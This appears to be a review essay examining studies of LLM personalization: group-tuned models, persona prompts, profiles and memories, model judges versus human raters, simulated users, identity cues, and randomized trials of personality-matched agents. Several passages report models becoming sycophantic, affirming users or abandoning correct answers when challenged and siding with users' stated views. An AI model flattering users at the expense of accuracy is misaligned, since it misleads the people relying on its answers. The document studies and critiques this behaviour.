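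Even a real difference in ratings wouldn't show which model a group prefers. Suppose women and men rank ten responses identically from least to most toxic, but women call the worst six toxic and men only the worst three. The men's labels mark the three responses in between as non-toxic, so a model trained on those labels will write more like them, and GPT-4o-mini will score it as more toxic. Yet if the men had to choose between one of those three responses and a milder one, they might choose the milder one just as often as the women would. The men's ratings reflect how toxic a response must be before they call it toxic, and training on a more lenient threshold can produce a worse-scoring model that neither group prefers.

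The men might also really mind such responses less and be happy with the model trained on their ratings. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because no group rated the model trained on its own feedback. Ali and colleagues describe the models trained on liberal, White and female feedback as showing "improvements", which assumes that GPT-4o-mini's standard is the correct one. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether conservative, Black or male users would agree with its scores.

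### Sycophancy as a side effect

Tuning a model to match a group's opinions more closely can still leave the group worse off if it makes the model less reliable in other ways. Zhao and colleagues tested whether tuning changed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Their test prompts did not name the user's group, and the fine-tuned versions received no persona, so any change had to come from the training.

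After DPO, models tuned to Democrats were more affirming than those tuned to Republicans, but less likely to abandon a correct answer. In one test, the models replied to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and a judge model scored how strongly each reply affirmed the poster. The versions tuned to Democrats scored 0.26 to 0.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those tuned to Republicans. In another test, the researchers answered each response with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The Llama model tuned to Democrats then replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 18.5% of questions, compared with 25.3% for the one tuned to Republicans.

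Only three of the seven measures of sycophancy varied between groups by more than chance would explain. Combining all seven into one score would hide much of the change, because increases on some measures would cancel decreases on others.

Some of what the judge scored as affirmation may be a difference of opinion. One post came from a man who had left work for several hours while his grandmother was in the hospital. A model tuned to Democrats faulted his employer, and one tuned to Republicans defended workplace rules. The most similar training question asked whether people had cut their working hours for their family, and the two groups' most common answers were opposite. The models' responses to the post may reflect the opinions in their training data.

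The training method also mattered. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the OLMo models lost an average of 11.9 points of accuracy after supervised fine-tuning but only 4.2 after DPO. Part of these losses may come from fine-tuning in general, as with the "personalization tax" on reward models. A comparison with a pooled model trained on the same replies would show how much.

### Factual accuracy with a persona

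Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos (2025, *MTPA*) looked for side effects of prompting models with personas. They built personas from real survey respondents and added them to questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 78.8% for GPT-4o and from 50.0% to 42.2% for a small Llama model, but rose from 80.0% to 86.5% for GPT-5 and from 70.0% to 77.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

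The abstract reports "hidden pockets of degraded factuality" in particular subgroups, but the evidence for them is weak. GPT-4o scored between 78.9% and 80.0% for personas from all ten countries tested. Gemini's scores, reported without confidence intervals, ranged from 70.9% for Mexican personas to 81.0% for Kenyan and Moroccan ones. All four scores without a persona are multiples of 10%, which suggests the test used very few questions. In the body of the paper, Tehenan and colleagues conclude that demographic personas do not fundamentally alter factual accuracy.

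The example prompt also instructs the model to always answer as a 32-year-old Indian woman. A model that follows this instruction may repeat a misconception it attributes to her. Such an error is only weak evidence that she would get a wrong answer if she asked the question herself.

*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) covers a more realistic case, in which 14 models had to answer correctly while following a user's preferences. With personalization, the strongest models gave wrong answers to 5% of the questions they had answered correctly without it, and some smaller models to more than 20%. These figures leave out wrong answers that became correct, so the net loss could be smaller.

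### Profiles and memories

Commercial assistants can store facts about a user and retrieve earlier conversations. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test called PRISK to separate the effects of these two features. They gave 13 models a user profile, excerpts from earlier conversations, both or neither. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, health, finances and preferences. The table shows averages over the 13 models, calculated from the published scores. The best possible score is 100.

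| Measure | Neither | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal references | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Including options useful to the user | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting bias toward the user's views | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

Wang and colleagues report average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, which are the drops in points between the "neither" and "both" columns. The profile caused most of the decline. Adding memory to it changed the scores little and slightly improved the first.

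It is hard to tell from these drops how much users would be harmed. The first score starts at 100 almost by definition, because a model without personal information has no irrelevant personal details to mention. The second measure compares each response with a long list of options that a model had judged useful for that user, so a good adviser who deliberately recommended only the best few would score badly. More worryingly, the chance of leaving out a useful option varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, which could mean that the models relied on stereotypes.

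The third measure has a similar problem. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the responses switched to the opposite side. Switching is a fault if the user asked a factual question, but it may be what the user wants when choosing between two holidays.

The models' tendency to side with users also depended little on who the user was. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic responses and retested them with 20 sets of personal information. They classified 57.8% of the queries as showing a general tendency and only 5.5% as specific to one profile. A comparison between a personalized and an ordinary assistant could therefore show a large change in behavior even if the models treated every group the same way.

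Model judges produced most of these scores. Six people checked a sample of 102 and agreed with the judges 84–90% of the time, but for two of the three measures they were evaluating the judge's existing score and explanation, which probably increased agreement. Wang and colleagues also asked people how useful the responses were, and found that large changes in the models' behavior did not always bring proportional changes in perceived usefulness.

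The harm was clearer but much smaller on tests with known correct answers. Adding a user profile to math, common-sense and general-knowledge questions lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 percentage points, although the correct answers did not depend on the user's identity.

Some of the side effects are easy to reduce. When Wang and colleagues told the models to consider whether they needed the personal information before responding, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 15.6 to 91.0. Its score for including useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9, far below the 83.0 it scored with no personal information.

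## Human raters compared with simulated users and identity cues

Most experiments in the previous section used stand-ins for people, which is normal practice. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 personalization papers from a leading 2025 conference. Eighteen used synthetic users, 17 used model judges, and only two ran studies with the system's intended users.

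### What raters thought of personalized responses

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, by Zhang, Liu and August, compares models with human raters at three steps of personalization. A model first infers facts about a user from earlier conversations, then picks the facts that matter for a new prompt, and then writes a response that uses them. The dataset contains 550 chatbot conversations from 50 real users.

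At the first step, raters found problems with an additional 22% of the inferred facts when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. The most common mistake was overgeneralizing, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone is learning French.

At the second step, three human raters and five models judged whether each of 3,969 facts was relevant to a particular prompt. Each rater judged about 20% of the facts relevant, while the models judged 40–60% relevant. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.43 between raters, 0.60 between models and 0.30 between a rater and a model. Agreement between two model judges is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with them. Raters and models may disagree even more than these figures suggest, because the rating screen, according to a caption, displayed the models'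 votes, which could have influenced the raters.

At the third step, the raters compared personalized responses with generic ones on a five-point scale, where 3 means no preference. In 54.6% of cases they preferred the generic response or had no preference, though their average rating slightly favored personalization. Every model judge's ratings favored it more strongly.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with average human rating |
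|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

These correlations are low, but the raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.33. At that level of agreement, a fourth rater's scores would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The best model judges therefore ranked the responses almost as well as another person would have. The judges' inflated scores are a bigger problem. Llama's scores had the highest correlation with the raters' scores, but its average preference for personalized responses was almost six times as strong as theirs.

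Some of the inflation comes from rewarding the appearance of personalization. Several open models gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user ("Given your interest in machine learning..."), but these mentions made almost no difference to the human raters. In an extreme example, *APM* (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them, and a judge's personalization score rose by 369%.

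Zhang and colleagues collected 1,101 ratings at the third step, but from only three raters and 80 items. Even if the items were independent, the 54.6% would be uncertain by about 11 points in either direction. The raters read a stranger's profile and said which response they preferred given each fact in it. The actual user might have found the same response more useful or more intrusive, and Zhang and colleagues agree that the user should ideally be the judge.

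### Users judging for themselves

Balepur and colleagues built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers the user selects, proposes ways to tailor its answer to a question, and writes a report. They tested it with synthetic users and a model judge, then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. Each researcher brought five papers and three questions. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, proposed actions and report content they judged.

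The complaints revealed nine common errors that the earlier tests had not measured. Profiles used the wrong terms for a person's field or wrongly applied a detail from one paper to all of that person's work. Proposed actions were too narrow or off topic, and reports were often too vague.

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether four model judges could predict these complaints. The judges were given the same context as the participants, a definition of each error and six examples, but none did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer. That baseline is demanding because each disliked output came with two liked ones, so always guessing "liked" scores 67%. A judge that caught 70% of the disliked outputs and wrongly flagged 30% of the liked ones would score only 70%. With roughly 280 complaints spread over many kinds of error, the significance tests could easily have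 missed such a small advantage. The judges may therefore have had some ability to predict what users wanted, but not enough to replace them.

Given a user's profile, a model judge chose personalized proposed actions over generic ones 91–95% of the time. In a pilot study, five users liked both kinds about equally, at around 60%. The judge was measuring whether the actions fitted the profile rather than whether users wanted them, which is what matters and what the users were deciding.

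All five pilot users preferred the personalized reports to those from the ordinary version of the tool. However, the personalized version also searched for papers with several queries instead of one, which might have improved the reports for any user. The main study didn't compare personalized reports with generic ones, so its 73% satisfaction rate doesn't show how much personalization contributed.

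Participants particularly valued control. Because a report takes minutes to write, they were willing to do some work beforehand. They preferred choosing from a list of actions to answering follow-up questions for every query. They liked highlights that showed where the report had been tailored, although some wrongly assumed that anything not highlighted was missing. Researchers who write a lot of code wanted code snippets, and theorists wanted formulas. A judge that sees only the finished report cannot assess how much control the user had in producing it.

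### Simulated users and group differences

Researchers also use language models to simulate users. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas and found that only 35% discussed whether the personas were representative.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked an AI agent to complete online shopping tasks, such as changing an order. A program checked whether the agent had succeeded, so the study needed no judge. The researchers had chosen 18 tasks on which the agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%.

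In Seshadri and colleagues' study with real users, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after accounting for age, education and experience with AI. The study compared every group with the same simulated users, so the simulated success rate was 50% for both and didn't reflect the 11-point gap. The simulated users had no assigned dialect, so the study doesn't show whether adding one would have revealed the gap.

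Giving simulated users a demographic identity can cause the opposite error, exaggerating the differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models answer survey questions as people with particular characteristics, then compared the answers with those of real respondents. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too large, and in at least half of cases the models picked the wrong group to target. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

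Such exaggeration would also lead researchers to plan human studies that are too small. A researcher who assumed a gap two to four times its true size would recruit only a quarter to a sixteenth of the people needed.

The same simulation can produce group differences that human raters don't show and understate ones that they do. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), people of different ages found videos about equally stimulating, but two models gave higher ratings when simulating younger viewers. Women gave higher ratings than men, and both models understated that difference. The researchers confirmed both mismatches with interaction tests.

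### Different cues for the same group

Many researchers study how models treat different groups by putting a cue in the prompt, such as a name, a stated identity or an earlier conversation, instead of recruiting members of those groups. They assume that different cues for the same group are interchangeable. Two studies from January 2026 tested this assumption.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice, where the right answer did not depend on race or gender. They measured how much adding a demographic cue to each prompt changed the answer. These changes had a correlation of 0.98 when the same type of cue signaled a Black or a White user, but 0.66 when different types of cue signaled the same race. The type of cue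 therefore affected the answers more than the group it signaled.

Conclusions about bias depended on the cue too. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue suggested that Black users got more favorable answers while another suggested the reverse. The same happened for gender. A study using one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The majority could be wrong, so these figures measure inconsistency rather than error.

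*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six identity cues across seven models. It tested for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, giving 24 combinations. Groups differed significantly in one combination when the cue was a name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), in nine when it was a real chat history, and in 20 when it was an identity stated in the user's own message. On two tasks, the difference between Black and White users found with chat histories reversed when the prompt stated their race.

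Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, much higher than those in the other study. But they compared the answers themselves, not the changes that a cue caused. A software engineer will get a higher salary recommendation than a cashier whichever cue the prompt contains, and such differences between questions raise the correlation. It can therefore be high even if the small differences between groups change direction from one cue to another.

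Chat histories are the most realistic of these cues, but they contain much more than identity. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per identity and did not control their topics, so some of the apparent group differences may come from what those people discussed.

### A cue as a diagnostic test

A cue works like a medical test for group membership. Its sensitivity is the share of group A that it labels A, and its specificity is the share of group B that it labels B. If the labeling errors have nothing to do with how much people benefit, then

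observed difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true difference

PPV is the share of people labeled A who belong to A, and NPV is the share of people labeled B who belong to B.

Suppose group A makes up 20% of users and gains 6 points more from a tuned model than group B does. A cue with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly labels 14% of all users as A and wrongly labels another 8% as A. Thus 64% of the users labeled A and 92% of those labeled B are labeled correctly, and the observed difference shrinks to (0.64 + 0.92 − 1) × 6 = 3.4 points. A study needs about three times as many people to detect this difference as it would with correct labels.

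Misclassification can also reverse the measured effect if the people a cue identifies are unusual members of their group. Suppose that a dialect cue identifies 30% of group A and nobody from group B. The tuned model handles the dialect badly, so these people lose 4 points, while the rest of group A gain 6 and group B gains 1. Group A gains 3 points on average, which is 2 more than group B. But the people labeled A lose 4 points while everyone else gains, so researchers relying on the cue would conclude that the model harms group A.

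Labeling errors also reduce the benefit of matching in practice, because misclassified users get the wrong model. In one version of the worked example from the first section, group A scored 2 points higher with its own model than with the B-tuned model, and group B scored 7 points higher with its own than with the A-tuned model. With equal groups and the B-tuned model as the best single model,

matching gain = ½ × sensitivity × 2 − ½ × (1 − specificity) × 7

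Perfect labels give a gain of 1 point. The gain falls to 0.55 points when the labels have 90% sensitivity and specificity, and to zero when they have 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If the labels are any less accurate, it is better to give everyone the same model.

Tonneau and colleagues measured something close to sensitivity by asking the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, 9–36% from names, 10% from dialect and less than 2% from chat histories. If a model changed its behavior only when it recognized the group, an effect of 10 points when race was stated would shrink to about 1 to 4 points with names and less than 0.2 points with chat histories. This could explain why the differences between groups were usually small with names and chat histories.

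Weak recognition cannot explain the reversals, though. OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. Dialect also changes a prompt's grammar and reading level, and reading level predicted the answers for all three models. A study of personalization should therefore use the cue that the finished product would have, and ask participants which group they belong to so that it can measure how often the cue is wrong.

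### Does a model's error vary by group?

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, developed a method for cases where a model's error varies by group. A model labels every text, people label a small sample, and the method uses the sample to correct the model's average for each group. In its simplest form,

corrected average = model's average on all texts + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

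The method also collects more human labels from groups for which it predicts larger model errors. This can help only if the error varies by group, so Mehrotra and colleagues first tested for such variation on three additional datasets covering irony, sarcasm and hate speech. They report that none of 21 tests was significant after a Bonferroni correction. Their table lists 24 tests, but the conclusion is the same. Two of the p-values were below 0.05, about what chance would produce, and the smaller was 0.031, far above the corrected cutoff of about 0.002. They decided not to use the method on the irony and hate-speech data.

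The check could easily have missed a real difference. On the sarcasm data, one version of the model disagreed with 38% of Black raters' labels and 28% of White raters' labels. Because only 117 labels came from Black raters, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 1 to 19 points, before correcting for the number of tests. The data are consistent with almost equal error rates or with a much higher error rate for Black raters.

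The errors on the main datasets were large. GPT-5.2's estimates of how offensive people aged 50 and over found Reddit comments were off by 25 to 28 percentage points, depending on the prompt. Correcting the estimates with a random sample of 200 human labels reduced the error to 5.6 points. Choosing whom to ask based on predicted error, instead of at random, reduced it only slightly further, to 5.2 points, and increased the average error across age groups.

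With the best version of this correction and unlimited model labels, using a model judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's. A correlation of 0.38, the highest in the table of judges above, would reduce the number by about 14%, while a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it by 64%.

### Simulation as a first screen

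Simulation is still useful before a human study, when the alternative is often no test at all. Balepur and colleagues used synthetic users to check whether citations were accurate and reports followed instructions, neither of which requires knowing what a particular person wants. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that creates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds and checks whether they interpret a study's questions the same way. Its designers use disagreement as a sign that a question may need rewording, and don't treat the answers as findings.

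Screening methods with simulated users can also reduce the number that need human studies. Suppose that 10 of 50 candidate methods help their target group, and the simulation passes 80% of those and 30% of the others. Researchers then need human studies of only 20 methods, 8 of which work, so the share of effective candidates rises from 20% to 40%.

The drawback is that the simulation rejected two useful methods. If simulated users understate the differences that matter to a minority, as they understated the difference between women and men in the video study, the rejected methods may be those that would have helped that minority most. Researchers can check this by also testing a few randomly chosen rejected methods on real members of the group.

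## Randomized and field studies of people using personalized AI

To learn whether a personalized model helps people, researchers have to randomly assign some of them to use it and measure the results. Three recent trials did this, but they adapted the AI to users' personalities, opinions or ways of working rather than to demographic groups.

### Twenty-five pairings per outcome

*Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) reports the largest of the three. Ju and Aral measured openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism in 1,258 people in the United States. Each person then had 40 minutes to make display ads for a think tank's year-end report with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images. Its prompt randomly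 set it to be high or low on each of the same five traits, which gave 32 possible agents. Participants learned only after the task whether their partner was a person or an AI.

The teams made 7,266 ads, and 1,168 other people rated the text, the image and how likely they were to click. For each outcome, Ju and Aral fitted a regression with a separate term for every combination of a human trait and an agent trait:

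β(h, a) × H(h) × A(a)

H(h) is the person's score on trait h, scaled from 0 to 1. A(a) is 1 if the agent is high on trait a and 0 if it is low. Five human traits and five agent traits give 25 interactions per outcome. Each β is the difference between a high-trait agent's effect on the people who score highest on h and its effect on those who score lowest.

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, described the interactions with p-values below 0.05. The table compares the number of these interactions with the number expected by chance if no pairing mattered.

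| Outcomes | Tests | Expected by chance | Significant in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ratings of teamwork | 150 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Three ratings of ad quality | 75 | 3.75 | 15 |
| Number of ads | 25 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Four measures of the ads' performance online | 100 | 5 | 6 |

The 20 teamwork results came from only seven pairings, as expected when the same people give all six ratings. The final version added a false-discovery correction, and no teamwork interaction remained significant. By then the earlier result had spread. MIT Sloan's explainer for general readers, *What is personality pairing?*, says that pairing conscientious people with conscientious AI improved teamwork.

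Some effects on ad quality did survive, but the three largest were all harmful, at 0.39, 0.29 and 0.26 standard deviations, which fits poorly with the paper's title. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), a press release, lists the harmful pairings as extroverted or neurotic people with conscientious agents, and conscientious people with agreeable agents. The best results came from extroverts with extroverted agents, and from open or conscientious people with conscientious agents.

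This pattern would have been hard to predict. Extroverts and conscientious people benefited from agents similar to themselves, but open people benefited from conscientious agents. In the 2025 version, agreeable agents improved open people's images but worsened their text, so an employer choosing an agent would need to know both the task and the worker.

The effects may also be less certain than they look. Ju and Aral randomized agents between participants but analyzed individual ratings, and each participant's ads received about 24 ratings. The 2025 version adjusted for correlation between ratings of the same ad but not between ratings of different ads by the same participant, and the main text of the final version describes no adjustment for the latter either. If any two ratings of one participant's work had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 23 × 0.1 = 3.3, and standard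 errors calculated without it would be too small by a factor of 1.8. A result that appeared to be three standard errors from zero would be only 1.7 away. Repeating the analysis with ratings grouped by participant would show how certain the effects are.

The weakest subgroup claim in the 2025 version concerned country of birth. According to its abstract, extroverted AI improved quality for Latin American workers but lowered it for East Asian workers. The improvement was in text and rated click likelihood, while the decline was in images, so the two results don't show that the groups responded differently on any one outcome.

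### Would matching beat one good agent?

As the first section showed, an interaction can be large even when everyone should get the same model. With an interaction of −0.39 standard deviations, if making an agent conscientious improved the least extroverted people's ads by 0.50, it would still improve the most extroverted people's ads by 0.11, and everyone should get the conscientious agent. If it improved the least extroverted people's ads by only 0.30, it would make the most extroverted people's ads worse by 0.09, and they would need a different agent.

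Ju and Aral did not compare any rule for assigning agents against giving everyone the single best agent, so the experiment provides no estimate of the gain from matching. Some results suggest that one agent might do well. In the 2025 version's analysis by country of birth, agreeable agents lowered rated click likelihood for people from every region except East Asia. Making the agent less agreeable for everyone could provide much of the benefit without a personality test.

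Researchers could answer this with the existing data through policy-value estimation. For example, they could test a rule that gives conscientious agents to everyone except extroverts. About half of the participants happened to get the kind of agent this rule would give them. Comparing it with "conscientious agents for everyone" depends only on the extroverts. If they are half the sample, that is about 629 people, split evenly between the two kinds of agent. This is enough to detect an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations in extroverts' average ad quality, or a gain of 0.11 across all participants. Researchers would have to choose the rule on one part of the data and test it on another, which would reduce the power further.

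Ju and Aral acknowledge most of this. They say they did not test deliberate pairing, and they describe the study as an existence proof for the potential of personalization. They also warn that the particular pairings may not carry over to other work, such as coding, and that a single 40-minute session cannot show how a working relationship develops.

Ju and Aral co-founded Pairium AI, which develops personalization technology. In the press release, Aral makes a stronger claim than the paper does, saying that matching the right type of personalization to the individual "maximizes performance on the task". Supporting that claim would require a comparison with a single agent, which the study lacks.

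### From ratings to clicks

Ju and Aral also tested 2,000 ads on the social network X, where they received nearly five million impressions. Ads with higher quality ratings did better. According to the press release, better text raised the click-through rate by about 7% and cut the cost per click by about 30 cents. The published paper attributes the cost saving to image quality instead, while the 2025 version had linked images to click-through and text to cost. The finding that good ads attract more clicks is believable, but the more specific findings seem to depend on the analysis.

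That finding supports using human ratings as a proxy outcome. It doesn't show that pairing people with suitable agents increases clicks, because the ads' ratings also depend on many other things, such as the participant's skill.

The regression for the online results included the 25 pairings, but it also controlled for ratings of text, image and click likelihood, which were made after the agent had influenced the ad. If an agent produced worse text and the ad lost clicks as a result, the regression would count the loss as an effect of the text, not of the pairing. The pairing terms therefore measure only effects that the ratings miss, and six of them are significant in the 2025 version, close to the five expected by chance. Leaving out the ratings would give each pairing's total effect on clicks.

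### A stranger's profile as a control

A smaller trial had a control group that helps separate the effects of personalization from those of other improvements. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025) studied 331 people with experience in marketing, design or product work. Everyone took tests of personality, reasoning and creativity, and a chatbot interviewed them about how they worked. They then worked with GPT-4o to write a marketing campaign for a fictional company selling lab-grown meat.

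For 114 participants, the assistant's prompt included a summary of their own test results and interview. Another 116 had a generic assistant with no profile, and the remaining 101 had an assistant with a different participant's profile. Kelley and colleagues call this last condition "partial" personalization, which is a confusing name for a mismatched control.

An assistant with the user's own profile raised campaign quality by 0.59 points on a ten-point scale compared with the generic assistant (p = 0.005). GPT-4o-mini scored the campaigns, and its scores correlated at 0.72 with those of 200 human experts on a sample of 100 campaigns. The gain was about 0.35 points when other models were the judges. It disappeared when the judge used criteria for an unrelated task, so the personalized campaigns weren't simply more eloquent.

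The comparison with a stranger's profile is less encouraging. The table shows the difference between each kind of profile and the generic assistant.

| Outcome | Own profile | Another person's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, for someone with no marketing skills | +2.4 (p = 0.03) | +1.4 (p = 0.21) |
| Creativity, best third of campaigns | +20.5 (p = 0.002) | +15.5 (p = 0.02) |
| Creativity, all campaigns | −1.4 | +2.8 |
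| Messages sent to the assistant | −2.3 | −2.4 |

The trial doesn't show that the user's own profile improved quality more than a stranger's. The gap between the two gains is 1.0, with a standard error of about 1.1 (p ≈ 0.36). Among the best campaigns, the gain in creativity with a stranger's profile was about three quarters as large as with the user's own. Any experienced worker's profile may give the assistant useful context, or may just make it produce material sooner instead of asking questions. The trial is also too small to rule out a large benefit from the right profile, since the 95% interval for the 5-point gap in creativity runs from about −8 to 18.

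Users could not easily tell the difference either. About 90% of people in both profile groups said the assistant seemed tailored to them, as did 72% of those with the generic assistant. Asking users whether a system feels personalized is therefore a poor way to check whether it is personalized.

The creativity gain may also result from how Kelley and colleagues selected campaigns. They measured creativity by how far a campaign's themes were from those of the average campaign, and across all campaigns the three groups scored about the same. The gain appears only in the top third, selected using quality scores that the assistant could affect. If personalization lifted some unusual campaigns into that third, its creativity scores would rise even if no one had become more creative.

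Kelley and colleagues make one subgroup claim, that personalization was especially helpful for people with fewer marketing skills. The estimated gain in quality fell by 0.23 points with each additional skill, but this interaction was not significant (p = 0.11). The 2.4-point gain in the table is an estimate for someone with no marketing skills. The average gain of 0.59 implies that the typical participant had about eight, so few people in the trial can have had none or almost none.

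Finally, the researchers excluded 130 of the 461 people they had recruited, including 65 who had used another AI tool and 42 who had not engaged with the interviewer and the assistant. If people given the generic assistant were more likely to turn to ChatGPT, for example, the people left in the three groups would no longer be comparable. Analyzing everyone who finished a campaign, whatever tools they used, would show whether the exclusions affected the results.

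### Introverts preferred the extrovert

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, asked 1,000 people in the United Kingdom to discuss a controversial topic with a GPT-5 model for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned whether the model was extroverted or introverted and whether it argued for or against a proposal, such as higher taxes on the rich. They had already measured each participant's extroversion and opinion, so they could compare matched and mismatched models.

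Matching models to users by personality did not work. Introverts and extroverts were equally satisfied with the extroverted model, but introverts were less satisfied than extroverts with the introverted one and rated it less competent, trustworthy and warm. Average satisfaction was 3.60 out of 5 for the extroverted model and 3.37 for the introverted one, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.064). A developer who gave introverts an introverted model would probably make them less satisfied, and would do better to give everyone the extroverted model. The A/B example in the first section shows the same pattern, with group A scoring higher with group B's model.

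Matching by opinion gave a different result. People on each side were more satisfied with the model whose answers fit their opinion, while the two models' average scores were similar. This is a crossover, so giving each person the matching model would probably work better than giving everyone the same one of the two. But the trial had no neutral model, and one that presented both sides fairly might have satisfied everybody more than a partisan one.

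Satisfaction was also a doubtful choice of outcome here. Participants rated the model that agreed with them as more persuasive, yet changed their opinions more after talking to the one that disagreed. Part of that change may be an artifact, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, even without a conversation. Still, the mismatch between ratings and behavior suggests that people may like a model for agreeing with them when an opposing argument would have taught them more.

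*Personality-Driven AI Agents* (Garg, M and DeLaPena, 2026) also found no personality that was best for all users of AI coding agents. Users disagreed about open and extroverted agents but trusted conscientious ones more consistently. Matching can help only when users disagree like this, but a developer who wanted a single agent could reasonably choose the conscientious one. In the advertising trial, conscientiousness was one of the riskier traits to give an agent, which supports Ju and Aral's warning about other tasks.

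### What persuasion trials compare

Persuasion researchers have often randomly assigned people to receive personalized messages. These trials are useful here for their designs rather than their results, because persuading someone is not the same as helping them.

The baseline matters as much in persuasion as in medicine. Eder and colleagues describe an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 debated people, with or without information about their demographics. With that information, GPT-4 was 81.7% more likely than a human opponent to increase a participant's agreement. That figure combines the effect of personalization with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Eder and colleagues also describe studies in which AI-written messages that fitted the recipient's personality worked better than messages that had not been personalized, though the individual effects were small for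 political ads.

As with tuned models, the personalized messages may simply have been better for everyone. A third group that receives messages written for a different personality makes it possible to split the gain:

matched − generic = (matched − mismatched) + (mismatched − generic)

Only the first bracket depends on sending each message to the right person. The trial by Eder and colleagues had matched and mismatched models but no generic one, so it could estimate only the first bracket. Kelley and colleagues had all three groups, but too few people to measure either bracket precisely.

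### What chatbots tell real users

The trials above used assistants that researchers had built. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) studied commercial products by asking 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 standard questions into their own accounts and return the answers. Nine questions were requests for recommendations, and four came from tests of medical knowledge and ethics.

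Answers varied much more between real accounts than between repeated calls to the same model without user history. When asked to recommend companies, the model named Tesla in 93% of calls without history but in only 35% of users' accounts. On one medical question with a single correct answer, users between them received all four possible answers.

Personalization probably explains some of this variation, but the study can't show how much, because a consumer app may also give the model different instructions and tools than a direct call does. Asking the same question from the same account with personalization on and off, in random order, would isolate its effect. To learn whether personalization helped users, researchers would also need to ask them about the answers or measure what they did with them.

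Observational studies can still show what different groups receive in practice. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues used answers collected in the same way to test 22 preregistered differences by race, gender or sexual orientation. Most were not significant after a false-discovery correction. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighborhoods. Preliminary evidence suggested that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and neighborhoods with slightly higher incomes. These differences could come from gender or from something associated with it, such as earlier searches. Either way, they would matter to users and may raise legal questions about discrimination.

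Prompts with invented user profiles produced much larger group differences than the real accounts did. The field data also showed failures to adapt. ChatGPT listed both Italian and Mexican food for 378 of the 387 users who got an answer about cuisines, and Ethiopian food for only four. It suggested a dating app aimed at queer people to only 14 of 77 queer users. It suggested Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, two of whom were queer men.

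### What users want personalized

For the same paper, Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people, split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person considered 20 questions from a set of 60 and said whether they would want the chatbot to tailor its answer using what it already knew about them. About two thirds wanted this for "What should I make for dinner tonight?", compared with 21% for help with Python code.

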